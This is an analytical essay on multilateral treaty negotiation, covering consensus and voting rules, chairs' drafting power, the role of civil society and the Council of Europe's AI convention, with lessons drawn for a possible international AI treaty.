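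India objected to the draft Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty because it did not commit the nuclear powers to eliminate their weapons by a set date, and because it could not enter into force until 44 named states, including India, had ratified it. India refused to let the Conference on Disarmament adopt the text or even send it to the UN General Assembly.

Australia bypassed this by submitting an identical draft to the Assembly as its own proposal on 22 August. "We regret that it had to be done this way," its ambassador, Richard Butler, told reporters, according to IPS's *Nuclear Test Ban Will Come Before United Nations* (1996). The Assembly adopted the treaty 19 days later. The official record, the UN General Assembly's *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty* (1996), shows 158 votes in favour, three against and five abstentions.

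India lost the vote, but the treaty still cannot enter into force without its ratification. Eight of the other named states have not ratified either, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The vote let states bypass the forum's consensus rule, but the text they adopted gave each of the 44 named states a veto over entry into force.

Even so, adoption allowed states to sign the treaty and set up an organisation that prepares its worldwide monitoring system. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) argues that the treaty functions in practice because all its signatories comply with the ban. Some of them might have stopped testing without the treaty.

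### The arms trade treaty in 2013

The United States had insisted on consensus in negotiating the treaty on the trade in conventional weapons, according to Global News' *U.N. General Assembly votes to regulate int'l arms trade*. In July 2012 the first conference ended without a treaty after the United States said it needed more time, and Russia and China quickly agreed. The General Assembly then called a final conference for March 2013, with a provision for returning to the Assembly if consensus failed again.

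This time the United States supported the text, but Iran, North Korea and Syria objected just as the president of the conference, Peter Woolcott of Australia, was about to declare it adopted. The UN's account on ReliefWeb, *Efforts to Replace Piecemeal System of Global Arms Restraint with Binding Treaty*, describes hours of argument over what consensus meant. Mexico's delegate suggested adopting the treaty anyway, arguing that the UN had no real definition of the word. Syria's delegate replied with a legal opinion that it meant the absence of a formal objection. Russia's delegate called Mexico's idea an "unacceptable manipulation", although Russia was not one of the three objecting states.

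Chairs have sometimes declared consensus despite an objection, but Woolcott did not. Kenya, speaking for itself and 11 other states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, proposed sending the text to the Assembly.

The UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty on 2 April 2013, five days after the treaty conference failed, by 154 votes to three with 23 abstentions. ReliefWeb's *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say 'Yes' to Arms Trade* reports that Iran complained that the treaty did not ban arms transfers to foreign occupiers, while Syria complained that it did not ban supplies to unauthorised armed groups. Several abstaining governments thought it favoured arms exporters over importers. China, Russia and India also abstained, according to MercoPress' *UN approves first-ever historic arms trade treaty* (2013).

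An all-but-one rule would not have saved this conference, because three states objected. Opponents of a treaty often have allies, or find them once another state has taken the blame for objecting first. The model's most attractive recommendation may therefore work less well in practice. A rule that allowed agreement despite, say, five objections would prevent a small group from blocking it but still give most regional blocs a veto.

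The consensus rule delayed the treaty by about eight months, but it may also have helped win American support. The Assembly voted on a text that negotiators had written to satisfy everyone. In both 1996 and 2013, the concessions they had made in the hope of consensus stayed in the treaty after consensus failed. A majority that expects to vote from the start has less reason to accommodate the minority.

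Both escapes also depended on having a complete text. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could not simply copy them after the November meeting in Geneva, because opponents had blocked the negotiating mandate and there was no finished draft to take to New York. A government that wants to prevent a treaty therefore has good reason to object early, before a draft is finished.

### The plastics talks

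The negotiators of the plastics treaty have never agreed on how to make decisions if consensus fails. Their draft rules allow a two-thirds vote as a last resort. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and some other governments objected, and at the second session, in Paris in 2023, delegates spent about two of their five days on the question. They then agreed on a statement that recorded their disagreement and moved on to the substance of the treaty. The rules still apply only provisionally, and calling for a vote would probably reopen the dispute.

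Work on the plastics treaty began in 2022 with a two-year timetable (CNA, *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*, 2026). Sessions in Busan in late 2024 and Geneva in August 2025 were each meant to be the last, but both ended without agreement (Jendrischik, *Plastikabkommen*, 2026). Governments elected a new chair, Julio Cordano of Chile, in February 2026 and held informal talks in Nairobi from 30 June to 3 July (Jennifer D., *Traité plastique*, 2026). Some supporters of a strong treaty complained that these talks shut them out, according to Eco-Business' *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry*.

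The main dispute is over how much plastic the world should make. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, an Associated Press report of 5 December 2026, says about 100 countries want the treaty to address growth in production. The European Union has said it cannot accept a treaty that deals only with waste. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on production. These public positions are incompatible for now, and they resemble the announcements in the bargaining model.

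Cordano has written an "aid to negotiations" with possible wording for each article, including an option to exclude production from the treaty. Campaigners had already complained in August that such a document retreated from the treaty's original aims, according to SEJ's *One Year On And The Global Plastics Treaty 'Is Going Backwards'* (2026). Cordano replies that everybody has to be able to accept the text. That is a reasonable aim for a chair who cannot count on a vote, but it gives the strongest opponents of limits a lot of influence over the wording. Delegates plan to discuss the document in the second week of December, and formal negotiations resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

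A vote might not secure production limits either. The 100 countries could win a two-thirds majority only if no more than 50 voted against them, which might happen if many governments abstained. Even if they won, some of the largest plastic producers would probably stay out of the treaty. Members could still cut their own use and restrict imports from non-members, so a treaty without those producers might be worth having. The threat of adopting a treaty by vote could also lead some opponents to compromise, but the threat is weak while governments dispute whether they can vote at all.

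### Treaties without key states, or no treaty

Defenders of consensus say that voting produces treaties that the most important states ignore. Critics reply that consensus produces no treaties. Each side has good examples:

| Subject | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Law of the sea | vote, 130 to 4 | in force; United States outside |
| Nuclear test ban | vote, 158 to 3 | not in force |
| Arms trade | vote, 154 to 3 | in force; United States, Russia and India outside |
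| Nuclear weapons ban | vote, 122 to 1 | in force; all nuclear powers outside |
| Kyoto Protocol | consensus | in force; United States never joined |
| Paris Agreement | consensus | in force; United States joined, then left twice |
| Fissile material | consensus required | no treaty |

As defenders of consensus argue, a majority vote cannot make a powerful state join a treaty. But the two climate agreements show that consensus can't either. American delegates did not block the Kyoto Protocol, even though the Senate opposed it. Delegates who raise no objection cannot guarantee what their legislature or next president will do.

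A government's vote is also a poor guide to what it does later. The United States voted for the arms trade treaty and signed it, but never ratified it and announced in 2019 that it would not. China abstained and joined in 2020. I think the critics' best argument is that a treaty can gain members in this way only if it has been adopted.

That argument is weaker for AI. If a country with a leading developer joined seven years late, the treaty's rules might no longer matter by then.

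For an AI treaty, seeking consensus first and allowing a two-thirds vote if that fails looks better than either method alone. Negotiators would have to try to satisfy the United States and China, but a government with little stake in the subject could not hold up the text for unrelated reasons. Opponents would probably fight this rule at the start, as they did in the plastics talks, so supporters would need to settle it before the first session on substance.

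They would also have to avoid restoring the veto through the conditions for entry into force. The test ban's negotiators did this by requiring named states to ratify. The Paris Agreement instead required ratification by 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of the world's emissions, and an AI treaty could use shares of computing power in the same way. But if one country had 60% of that computing power, any threshold above 40% would let it keep the treaty from taking effect.

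## Who writes the text

A decision rule sets how many governments must accept a treaty, but someone has to draft the text first. Opponents must then argue for removing anything they dislike in the draft, such as the word "shall" in the reporting clause, while supporters of a missing provision must find the wording, allies and meeting time to get it added.

In the hypothetical negotiation, the chair's draft required governments to report training runs but included no inspections. A delegation that wanted inspections would have to draft the provisions itself, while opponents could wait for time to run out. Austria's early landmine drafts likewise left out help for victims, and campaigners had to persuade negotiators to add it.

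The size of this advantage depends partly on the draft's formal status. At some conferences the draft is a "basic proposal", which stands unless the required majority rejects it. If 150 states vote and it takes a two-thirds majority to add or remove a clause, 51 states can keep a clause that is already in the draft, but adding the same clause to a draft without it would take 100 votes.

The International Law Commission's draft for a 1958 conference on the law of the sea had this protected status, according to the United Nations' *Memorandum by the President of the Conference on document A/CONF.62/WP.10* (1977). The chairs' drafts at the conference that opened in 1973 did not, and any delegation could propose changes to them. But delegates seldom have time to reopen everything, so even an unprotected draft gives its writer an advantage.

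### Four kinds of drafter

| Drafter | Example | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead state | Austria, on landmines | speed and a consistent aim | others may see one country's treaty |
| Chair | law of the sea | knows what governments might accept | governments may suspect bias |
| Secretariat | IAEA, on nuclear accidents | technical staff and earlier texts | staff have no authority to settle political disputes |
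| Expert body | International Law Commission, on the law of treaties | careful, consistent wording | slow, and may misjudge what governments want |

Having one state lead the drafting works best when the other participants already share its aim. An American or Chinese draft of an AI treaty would come from a government whose consent the treaty needs, but the other government would probably search it for hidden advantages. A draft from a third country would avoid that suspicion, but neither power would feel responsible for it.

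Secretariats often have more influence than their formal role suggests. In the UN's commission on trade law, for example, the secretariat's first background studies often include draft provisions, and the same staff later write a commentary on the text, according to the United Nations review of treaty-making. Simonelli's results suggest that governments tolerate this more easily on technical subjects than on security.

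The International Law Commission assigns the first draft to one of its members, the special rapporteur. The full commission then takes the articles through a preliminary stage and two readings, nine steps in all, and governments comment along the way. No step has a fixed length. When the commission finishes, the General Assembly decides what to do with the result. This process suits writing down rules that states already follow. It would work badly for AI, because there is little settled practice and the technology could change several times between readings.

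### What a chair knows and controls

Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, argues that governments that guard their independence let a chair run their talks because large negotiations tend to fail without one. Delegates face too many subjects and proposals, and a majority can often form against any proposal. Delegates also hide what they would accept, because a government that reveals its limit may get nothing better. Sometimes the group also needs one person to negotiate with outsiders on its behalf.

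Talks can fail when governments hide how far they would compromise. Suppose delegates are arguing over how soon after the start of a training run a government must report it. States with large developers publicly demand 90 days but would accept as few as 20. The other states publicly demand a report on the first day but would accept a deadline of up to 40 days. Any deadline from 20 to 40 days would satisfy both groups, but neither knows this because each has hidden its limit.

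If both groups confide in the chair, the chair can propose 30 days and save the treaty. But the chair could also propose 20 or 40 days, and delegates would accept either. The information that lets a chair find an agreement therefore also lets the chair choose who gains more from it. Tallberg assumes that chairs will use it to favour their own interests.

Chairs have other private information too, because they can call on the secretariat's experts and they learn the procedural rules better than most delegates. They also control the order of subjects, the size and frequency of meetings, and who speaks. They summarise what delegates have agreed, and when everyone is tired, the summary can matter as much as the discussion. Perhaps most importantly, a chair can replace rival proposals with a single text.

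Governments can limit the chair's power by electing someone from a country with moderate or weak preferences on the subject, setting a time limit, or appointing two chairs who watch each other. The decision rule also affects this power. Under consensus, the chair has to find an agreement that satisfies everyone, and few do. Voting allows more possible agreements, so the chair has more freedom to favour one of them. A skilful chair is therefore more important under consensus, but a biased one can do less harm.

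Tallberg also sets out a rival theory, in which chairs try to be neutral because everyone expects it, and persuade delegates through the legitimacy of the office. Walker and Biedenkopf (2020), in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, conclude that parties to the climate talks let a chair mediate on substance only when they believe the chair is competent and acts in good faith. A chair can have a stake in the result and still be trusted, and Tallberg (2002), in *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining*, notes that many researchers now think such mediators may be the most effective.

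The theory is hard to test from the public record. If a chair proposes 40 days and everyone accepts, outsiders cannot tell whether 40 was the only possible deal or the chair's favourite among several.

### The single text on the law of the sea

Most UN conferences start from a draft that another body has prepared. The law of the sea conference had none, and its first long session, in Caracas in 1974, produced many proposals but no common text. Lake's *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference* recounts that delegates in Geneva the next year were deadlocked for six weeks before they asked the chairs of the three main committees to write a common text. The chairs handed out their "informal single negotiating text" as the session closed. According to the United Nations, a covering note called it a "procedural device" that committed no one.

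Governments began to act on the text well before the treaty became binding in 1994. By 1977 many coastal states had extended their fishing zones, and most of them justified this by the "law emerging" in the conference's second committee, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1977)139* (1977).

The chairs had the most freedom in the summer of 1977, when the conference asked its president, Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, to work with the committee chairs to combine the texts. Amerasinghe could make suggestions, but each chair had the final say on their own committee's subjects. In the combined text, they included a preamble and final clauses that the conference had not yet discussed. They also kept Jamaica as the seat of the new seabed authority, as the first committee's chair had written in the 1975 text, though Malta and Fiji had since offered to host it. Delegates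 later chose Jamaica, and the authority is now in Kingston.

The most disputed changes concerned seabed mining. Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the first committee, added a rule for what would happen if a future conference failed to agree on revising the mining system. He considered this a possible compromise. The text came out on 20 July, five days after the session ended, according to the UK Parliament's *Law of the Sea Conference* (1977), so delegates could not object before publication. Elliot Richardson, the head of the American delegation, condemned both the mining provisions and the way Engo had produced them.

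Governments tightened the rules the following April. The decision, recorded in the United Nations' *Reports of the Committees and Negotiating Groups* (1978), barred any one person, "whether it be the President or a Chairman of a Committee", from changing the text unless the change had been presented to the full conference and had "widespread and substantial support". Some delegates had wanted a slightly stricter test, and an earlier version had required the backing of an "overwhelming majority". Delegates also set up seven negotiating groups on the hardest subjects.

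At the same session the conference voted by a wide margin to let Amerasinghe remain president despite no longer being in Sri Lanka's delegation. Oxman (1979) reports in *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of The Sea* that the votes in favour came from Africa and Asia, with some Western support, and those against from Latin America.

The method did produce a treaty. Tommy Koh of Singapore, who later became the conference's president, describes the authority of the president and the three chairs as unprecedented. In *The Negotiating Strategy of UNCLOS III*, the Canadian diplomat Alan Beesley, who chaired the drafting committee, called the conference "a smashing success". But the United States voted against the convention in 1982 over seabed mining. Engo's text alone does not explain that vote, since negotiators had rewritten it several times and the United States had a new government.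 The text did make the talks harder, because it convinced a major power that the process was unfair.

One of the seven group leaders, Satya Nandan of Fiji, later used a similar method at a UN conference on fish stocks. He circulated a draft at the end of the July 1993 session and consulted governments informally. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that within months they had agreed on about 90% of it. Disagreement over the rest, including how cautious to be when scientific evidence is incomplete, helped prolong the talks until August 1995.

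### Montreal, Kyoto and Rome

Winfried Lang, an Austrian diplomat, formally chaired the talks on the Montreal Protocol. In April 1987, the United States was pressing for deep cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals, and the European Community for little more than a freeze. But it was Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian scientist who ran the UN Environment Programme, who invited about ten heads of delegation to closed meetings and then wrote an informal text that combined a freeze with cuts in stages. Delegates kept this structure and, in September, agreed to halve consumption of the main chemicals by the end of the century.

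Tolba could do this partly because nobody suspected an international official of protecting a national chemical industry. Tallberg expects such officials to favour the most ambitious governments, as Tolba did. How much Tolba shaped the protocol is uncertain, because the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole and the prospect of substitute chemicals were also pushing governments in that direction.

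By the Kyoto conference ten years later, Raúl Estrada of Argentina had chaired the climate talks for more than two years and knew the main delegations well. The conference was due to end on 10 December 1997. In the early hours of the 11th, Estrada began taking exhausted delegates through the protocol article by article, bringing down the gavel on each one as soon as it seemed settled.

The last serious fight was over emissions trading, which lets a country that cuts more than it must sell the difference to another. The United States insisted on it, while China and India objected. Estrada stopped the meeting briefly and returned with a short separate article that allowed trading but left the rules for later, and governments took until 2001 to agree on them. When developing countries attacked the article on voluntary targets, Estrada dropped it. Neither question went to a vote. Estrada decided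 both by judging which objections delegates would press to the end.

This approach depends on trust that a chair can quickly lose. At the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009, newspapers published a draft that the Danish hosts had shown to only some governments. Many developing countries concluded that the real talks were happening elsewhere, and the conference ended by merely "taking note" of a political accord. In 2014 a negotiator in the next round of talks demanded a process that would produce a "text that Parties can call their own", according to the campaign group Third World Network. The text governments assembled was so unwieldy that by June 2015 they were asking the co-chairs to shorten it (Third World Network, 2015).

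The plastics negotiators had a similar experience in August 2025, when both supporters and opponents of production limits rejected the chair's draft in Geneva. The current chair, Julio Cordano, previously led Chile's climate negotiators, according to Mongabay (2026), and has been more cautious, offering options instead of a finished compromise.

Philippe Kirsch, a Canadian diplomat, took a much bigger risk at the conference on an International Criminal Court, held in Rome from 15 June to 17 July 1998. The starting text had well over a thousand pairs of square brackets. In July, Kirsch's team issued two papers that narrowed the options on the hardest questions, and noted which ones delegates supported. In the early hours of the last day, the team distributed a complete statute without brackets and asked governments to accept or refuse it as a whole.

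The package had something for most governments. France got a clause letting a new party exempt its nationals from the court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years. States that wanted a strong court got a prosecutor who could open investigations without a government's request. But that evening India proposed amending the statute to ban nuclear weapons, and the United States proposed amending it so that the court would need consent from the accused person's own country.

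Norway moved that the conference take no action on either amendment, and its motions passed by 114 votes to 16 and 113 to 17. This let governments that agreed with India about nuclear weapons protect the package without voting against India's proposal. The conference then adopted the statute by 120 votes to seven, with 21 abstentions. Kirsch's method produced a treaty in the time available, but the United States, China and India did not join it.

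### How campaigners take part

The Rome talks are also a good test of how much outsiders can change a draft. The International Law Commission wrote the first draft in 1994, and campaigners disliked much of it. Under that draft, the prosecutor could act only after a complaint from a state or a referral by the UN Security Council. The court also needed the council's permission to prosecute over any conflict the council was formally dealing with, so one permanent member's veto could stop a case.

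About 25 organisations formed the Coalition for the International Criminal Court in 1995 to argue for something stronger. By the Rome conference it had some 800 members, and more than 200 organisations were accredited. The rules let accredited organisations receive official documents and attend formal meetings, except those of the drafting committee. A few could address the conference. None had a vote or the right to enter informal meetings, where delegates did much of the bargaining.

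The coalition made up for this mainly with information. It divided its members into teams, each of which followed one part of the statute and questioned delegates as they left closed meetings. A country with three delegates could not cover several meetings at once, so small delegations came to rely on the teams' reports. The coalition also counted governments' positions on the main disputes and published the results, which daily newspapers at the conference carried. The published counts made it harder for opponents to claim that the conference was evenly divided.

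Some campaign organisations lent lawyers to small delegations, who could then enter rooms that were closed to observers. Others supplied wording for the statute. A women's caucus pressed for it to name rape, sexual slavery and forced pregnancy as crimes, and the final text names all three. The Holy See and several Arab governments resisted parts of this language, so delegates added narrow definitions.

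Supporters of a strong court got the independent prosecutor and, based on a proposal from Singapore, a reversal of the Security Council's role. Under the final statute, a case goes ahead unless the council votes to postpone it, so a single veto can no longer stop a case but can prevent its postponement. Supporters did not get a rule that arrest by a member state would be enough to give the court power over a suspect. The coalition cannot take all the credit, because about 60 governments wanted much the same things. Its clearest contribution was to help the smaller ones pursue those goals.

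Critics object that nobody elected these organisations and that the richest ones are mostly Western. Negotiators also need some privacy, since a delegate may not suggest a concession if the press will report it the next morning. At the fish stocks conference, Nandan let the Earth Negotiations Bulletin report on informal talks as long as it did not say which government had made which statement. That seems a good compromise for AI talks, where some outsiders would want to know the arguments and others to pressure the people making them. Access for outside groups also caused disputes at the Council of Europe.

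### AI companies and scientists

AI companies have a stronger claim to be heard than most industries, because they hold much of the relevant knowledge. The invented clause, for example, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An engineer who plans training runs would notice at once, as a diplomat might not, that a company could train a model in two stages and report neither, or improve an existing model with far less computing than the original run needed.

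The same engineer might have a reason to keep quiet. If a company planned a run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations, it would benefit from a threshold of 10²⁶ and could defend that figure on plausible technical grounds. Established companies might even welcome expensive reporting rules if smaller competitors could not afford to follow them. The usual worry about capture is that an industry will shape rules to suit itself, and it can do so without anyone lying.

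Earlier treaties offer different ways to handle this:

- **Full membership.** In the International Labour Organization, each country sends two government delegates, one for employers and one for workers, as the United Nations review explains. They vote on treaties individually. An AI version would give developers a vote, but there is no obvious equivalent of a trade union for everyone whom an AI system might harm.
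- **Technical partnership.** Before states finished the Chemical Weapons Convention, many ran trial inspections at chemical plants with the industry's help. The trials showed how inspectors could look for weapons without learning trade secrets. AI companies have the same worry about inspectors seeing their models.
- **Exclusion.** The WHO's tobacco convention requires governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's interests. This makes sense when an industry's sales are themselves the harm. Most governments want AI companies to succeed, so few would accept it for AI.

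The second approach looks the most promising for AI. Companies could submit written evidence, answer questions in technical meetings, and test methods for reporting and inspection, while governments alone wrote the text. But rules on observers would not be enough, because each government chooses its own delegates. Company executives sat on some European delegations in the ozone talks, and fossil fuel lobbyists worked closely with Gulf delegations in the climate talks of the 1990s. A conference could at least require every delegate to disclose who employs and pays them.

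Independent scientists can check what companies say. In April 1987 the UN Environment Programme brought ozone researchers together in Würzburg to compare their computer models. The results were close enough that delegates could stop arguing about whether the chemicals would do serious damage and concentrate on how far to cut them. AI researchers disagree more about the risks, and AI companies hold some of the best evidence. Many leading researchers work or have worked for those companies. Governments would therefore need their own engineers, with legal access to company data, to get much from a scientific panel.

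Scientists also can't settle the political part of the question. They might estimate how much more dangerous a model becomes with ten times the computing power, but governments have to decide how much danger justifies a limit. If a panel recommends one threshold as though it followed from the evidence alone, delegates who dislike the number will have reason to attack the science.

### Whether taking part makes governments join

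Helping to draft a treaty might also make governments more willing to join it. Elsig and Milewicz tested this in *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, using 52 treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005. They found that states that took part in the negotiations were more likely to sign, but not reliably more likely to ratify.

Diplomats who negotiate a treaty may come to support it for two reasons. They become attached to wording they helped to write, partly because a successful text is good for their careers, and they feel bound to honour the bargains they make with colleagues. After the talks on the Cartagena Protocol, for instance, Brazil's deputy negotiator was pleased that one article matched the delegation's instructions "almost word for word", although Brazil had hesitated to propose it. Diplomats can urge their governments to sign, but they have little influence over the legislators who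 consider ratification.

Elsig and Milewicz used the Cox model that Moser and Rose applied to trade deals, with records of signatures and ratifications up to 2008. They first measured participation by the size of each country's mission to the UN in New York. Each additional diplomat there was associated with a 0.8% to 1.9% higher chance of signing at any given time. For 13 prominent treaties, they could count the delegations themselves, and each additional delegate was associated with a 1.5% to 5.3% higher chance of signing. Delegation size was linked to ratification in one version of the analysis, but the link disappeared when they added other factors.

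Larger delegations were more likely to sign, but the effect was modest for most countries. A delegation near the top of the range, apparently about three people larger than one near the bottom, was only 1.05 to 1.17 times as likely to sign. The paper also finds that a country sending 52 delegates was between two and almost 15 times as likely to sign as one sending none, but very few governments face that choice.

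A simpler explanation is that a government that cares about a treaty may both send more people and be readier to sign. Elsig and Milewicz reply that delegation size has little to do with national power or wealth. But a small country can care a great deal about one subject. Counting delegates also doesn't show who wrote the text. Elsig and Milewicz acknowledge that a better test would compare each delegation's proposals with the final text.

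The finding about ratification is probably the more useful one for AI. Events can produce the same gap between signing and ratifying. In the three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the number of signatories to a convention on terrorist financing rose from 42 to 131, but many of them were slow to ratify. An AI accident could lead to a similar rush of signatures followed by slow ratification.

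Negotiators could try to give the people who control ratification an earlier role. From 1985 a group of US senators observed arms talks with the Soviet Union, and in 1988 the Senate approved the treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to five. But senators also observed the Kyoto talks, and the resulting treaty never had a chance of Senate approval.

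## How the Council of Europe negotiated its AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, produced the first binding treaty on AI. Countries outside Europe had joined its earlier conventions on cybercrime and data protection, and its members wanted non-European countries to join this one too. Negotiators first met in April 2022 and approved a text in March 2024, and ministers adopted it that May. This was a little faster than most treaty negotiations, partly because the negotiators let each government decide how far the treaty would apply to private companies.

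### From study group to negotiating committee

In September 2019 the Council of Europe's governing body, the Committee of Ministers, set up a committee to study whether AI needed new law. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, gives the fullest account of what followed, drawing on seven interviews, mostly with participants. The study committee recommended a binding treaty in December 2020, consulted companies, academics and campaigners, and listed the treaty's possible elements a year later. Those consulted broadly supported a binding text but disagreed over whether it should regulate companies directly.

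The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in January 2022. Its terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), called for a legal framework that "can be composed of a binding legal instrument of a transversal character", with a deadline of 15 November 2023. That wording left open whether the framework would include a binding instrument, but in June 2022 the Committee of Ministers told the CAI to negotiate one.

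"Transversal" meant that the treaty would apply across sectors. Bertuzzi, in *Europe's Push to Regulate AI Accelerates*, interprets the mandate as covering both public bodies and companies. That is a natural reading, but the terms of reference never mention the distinction, so governments could still argue about it.

The committee was cheap to run. Its planned budget for meetings in 2022 and 2023 was about €396,000, and it had one and a half secretariat posts.

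### Who took part

Each of the 46 member states had one vote. The EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See and Israel could take part but not vote. Even so, Hoxtell found that the United States and the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, dominated the talks. The Commission spoke for 27 of the 46 member states. The United States had influence because the others badly wanted it to sign.

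Russia left the Council of Europe on 16 March 2022, less than three weeks before the first session, which was held in Rome according to Global Partners Digital. China and India were absent throughout, and few developing countries took part. According to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), 7th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023), Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay became observers only in October 2023. The negotiations ended five months later.

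The EU also controlled when serious work began. It was still writing its AI Act, a detailed law that covers companies as well as public bodies, and did not want the treaty to conflict with that law. Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave them a negotiating mandate in November 2022. Hoxtell dates the real start of negotiations to spring 2023, so most of the bargaining took about a year.

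The full committee met ten times, for a total of 33 days, before it approved the text, based on the dates on the Council of Europe's page *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*. Six of those sessions took place in 2023, although the budget had provided for four. Delegates also held shorter drafting meetings online.

### The closed drafting group

A first text, the "zero draft", was ready by the second session in September 2022. According to the official record, the committee used that session to create a drafting group open only to potential parties to the treaty. The restriction let the United States take part but excluded the campaigners, academics and companies with observer status.

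According to a Euractiv report quoted in Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence*, the United States had asked for a closed group to keep countries' positions private. Euractiv's anonymous sources said that the committee never formally agreed to this, and that the secretariat, under American pressure, wrote the minutes as if it had. The secretariat's report of the next session, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), 3rd Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023), describes the closed group as already decided. Because the secretariat also wrote the disputed minutes, this report does not disprove Euractiv's account.

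In January 2023, several organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and the Istanbul Bar Association, asked to join the drafting group or at least observe it, and four member states were sympathetic. The chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, replied that outsiders had already done a good deal to shape the preparatory work. He proposed that the full committee meet before and after every drafting meeting, and that everyone receive the new wording, with reasons, within days. The committee agreed to this and kept the group closed. It also accepted the chair's revised zero draft as the basis for negotiation, though it had been finished only the week before.

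Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) argued that closed drafting broke the committee's own terms of reference, which called for an "inclusive consultation process". The critics who signed Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023) still supported a treaty and asked governments to build on the preparatory committee's proposals.

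Governments told Hoxtell that a closed group was faster and let them speak more frankly, since their positions had been leaking. Observers fared worse than Schneider had suggested. They had little time to comment on drafts and could not consult their own members about the drafting group's documents, which were confidential. They still won some changes, including a duty to assess AI's effects on human rights and a passage on the environment in the treaty's official commentary.

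The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), 10th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2024) records that, at the last session, Europe's network of national human rights institutions objected both to the text and to how the committee had examined it. An open drafting group would have been fairer to these observers, but it probably would not have changed the outcome on companies, because the governments that disagreed on that issue had made their positions widely known.

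### The dispute over private companies

The United States said from the start that it could accept binding rules only for public bodies and for companies working on their behalf. Congress had not passed a general law on AI, and President Biden's AI executive order mostly covered federal agencies. American negotiators did not want to promise more than their government could require at home. Canada, Japan, Israel and the United Kingdom supported them.

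The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a government exempted them, which negotiators called an opt-out. The American side wanted an opt-in, which would leave companies out unless a government chose to include them. The Council of Europe (2023) published a draft on 18 December that still contained three versions of the clause:

| Text | Public bodies and their contractors | Other companies |
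|---|---|---|
| Draft, option A | covered | covered in the same way |
| Draft, option B | covered | governments take "appropriate steps" |
| Draft, option C | covered | covered, but governments address the risks "progressively" |
| Final treaty | covered | each government applies the treaty's rules or takes "other appropriate measures" |

The November deadline had already passed when the committee met on 23 January 2024. A senior official told delegates to finish by March so that ministers could adopt the treaty at the organisation's 75th anniversary in May. According to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), 9th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2024), Schneider asked delegates not to make new proposals or reopen agreed wording, and to concentrate on the disputed parts. Delegates also had smaller disagreements to settle, such as whether governments must "ensure"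 certain results or only "seek to ensure" them.

The talks stalled over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if it did, according to the law firm Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The dispute was still unresolved when the final session began on 11 March, but the committee approved a text by 14 March.

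The compromise is close to option B. Every party must address the risks from companies' use of AI, and must declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's rules or in some other way. Hoxtell calls this an opt-in, while Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI*, calls it an opt-out. Neither label quite fits, because a government that declines to apply the rules to companies still has a vague duty to address the risks.

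In the declarations made so far, Norway has said it will apply the treaty's rules to companies in full, and the EU has said it will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine was vaguer and promised "other appropriate measures" without naming any.

The EU could make this concession without losing much, because companies operating in the EU had to follow the AI Act whatever the treaty said, and EU officials expected compliance with the Act to satisfy the treaty. Businesses seem to have reached a similar conclusion early. Hoxtell notes that their attendance fell considerably after the committee released a consolidated draft in July 2023.

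### National security and other concessions

The two sides' roles were reversed on national security. According to Hoxtell's interviewees, the United States wanted the treaty to cover national security uses of AI, partly because this would make it harder for governments that abuse human rights, such as China's, to join. The EU refused, and the United States eventually gave way. EU member states control their own security policy and had insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act, so the Commission had no mandate to include it in a treaty.

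The final text lets governments exempt national security activities, with the "understanding" that these respect international law and democratic institutions. Campaigners counted the phrase as a success, but several versions of the clause in the December draft had allowed the exemption only "if" the activities respected international law. An "understanding" sounds more like an assumption than a condition, which would make it harder to argue that a government had lost its exemption by breaking the law.

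Negotiators had little room to bargain over military AI, because the Council of Europe's statute excludes national defence from its work. Governments had in effect settled whether the convention would cover it when they chose the forum.

Negotiators also saved time in January 2023 by moving the method for assessing AI's effects on human rights into a separate, non-binding document with a later deadline. The committee published that document in November 2024. Unlike the missing annex to the pandemic agreement, it did not delay the convention's signature.

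Negotiators also weakened or removed other provisions. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* lists requirements on health, the environment and human oversight among those removed. Hoxtell concludes that the treaty applies existing rights to AI rather than creating new ones.

### Many signatures and one ratification

The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU signed that day, along with six smaller European countries. By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

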